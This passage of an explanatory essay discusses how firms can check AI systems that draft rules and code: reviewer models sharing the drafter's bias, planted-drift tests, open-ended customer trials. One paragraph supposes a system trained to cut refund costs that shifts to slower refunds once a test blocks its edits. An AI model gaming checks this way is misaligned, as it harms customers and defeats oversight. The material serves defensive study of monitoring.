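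AI systems can also look for faults that nobody has described in advance. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about logic bugs, in which a program breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the crashes that ordinary tools detect. Anthropic's researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. A firm's unwritten rule that only the stock module reads the stock table is a similar implicit rule.

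The main objection is that a reviewer built on the same model as the drafting system may share its tilt. Suppose the firm uses the reviewer's figures as the "right amounts" in its CUSUM chart, and the reviewer shares 80p of the £1 tilt. The chart will then show a shortfall of only 20p, and the average wait for an alarm will rise from 530 offers to about 3,100. If the reviewer shares the full £1, the chart will show no shortfall and the stingy system will appear fair. Using a model from another supplier should help somewhat, though models from different suppliers also make some of the same errors.

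Besides shared training, another problem is that a reviewer can take its standard from the work under review. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models that wrote specifications for programs containing faults. When a faulty program passed verification, it was more often because the fault had misled the model than because the specification was too weak. A reviewer of the furniture firm's code could likewise see three parts of the program reading the stock table directly and conclude that this is the intended design.

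The opposite mistake is to describe the intended design and miss the actual program. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a data-storage system, and got essentially the textbook version of the method Etcd uses. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd itself. Descriptions of this kind by leading models scored nearly 100% for correct form and about 46% for agreement with the real code. Newer models may do better, but correct form is evidently not enough to show that a description of a program's current state is accurate.

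The objection is much weaker when people can check what the reviewer finds. If an AI system reports that customers without an account can't return anything, and lists the steps, an employee can try them in five minutes, and it doesn't matter whose judgment the system shares. Keles trusts bug reports more than claims of correctness because one concrete example is enough to establish a bug, while a claim of correctness covers every case. AI review of the whole is therefore already useful for finding problems. A report that finds none is much less useful, and least useful on questions such as fairness or clarity, where the answer is mostly judgment.

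A firm can test how far to trust a clean report by planting problems. It could copy its rulebook, create a drift by adding 20 small edits that all lean the same way, and see whether the reviewer notices. If the reviewer catches 18 of 20 drifts planted this way, a clean report on the real rulebook is some evidence that it hasn't drifted. Planted drifts may be easier to find than real ones, especially if the people who write them have different habits from the drafting system, so the firm should include some that the system produced under slightly biased instructions.

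### Trouble that nobody thought to measure

All these checks depend on what someone chose to look at. The firm charts its compensation offers but perhaps not its delivery times, and the Appeals Council's questions test whether judges followed policy, not whether the policy was good. Critics of aggregate checks can reasonably say that harm will occur in the areas nobody chose to check.

That is true of narrow measures, but a broad one can catch faults that nobody imagined. The replay of 200 old returns would reveal a demand for photographs, a clash over order numbers or a broken button, because each of these stops returns from succeeding. Comparing January's policy with December's needs no measure, because the reader sees every difference and can object to something that nobody would have thought to count. This works for a rulebook that someone can read in an afternoon, but much less well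 for a large program.

Measuring one problem can also shift it to something the firm doesn't measure. If the firm's system learned in training to lower refund costs, and the replay test blocks edits that stop returns, the system may start to propose slower refunds. January's returns would all still succeed, but they would take six weeks instead of one. The firm can make this harder by keeping some measures out of the system's training and changing them from time to time. It can also judge results by what customers experience rather than by the wording of the rules.

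Some checks should be open-ended. Every few months, the firm could ask 20 people to buy something, return it and write down whatever bothered them. A fault that affects 1% of returns would show up only about 18% of the time, but one that blocks a third of them would almost certainly appear, even if no chart, test or theorem was designed to detect it.
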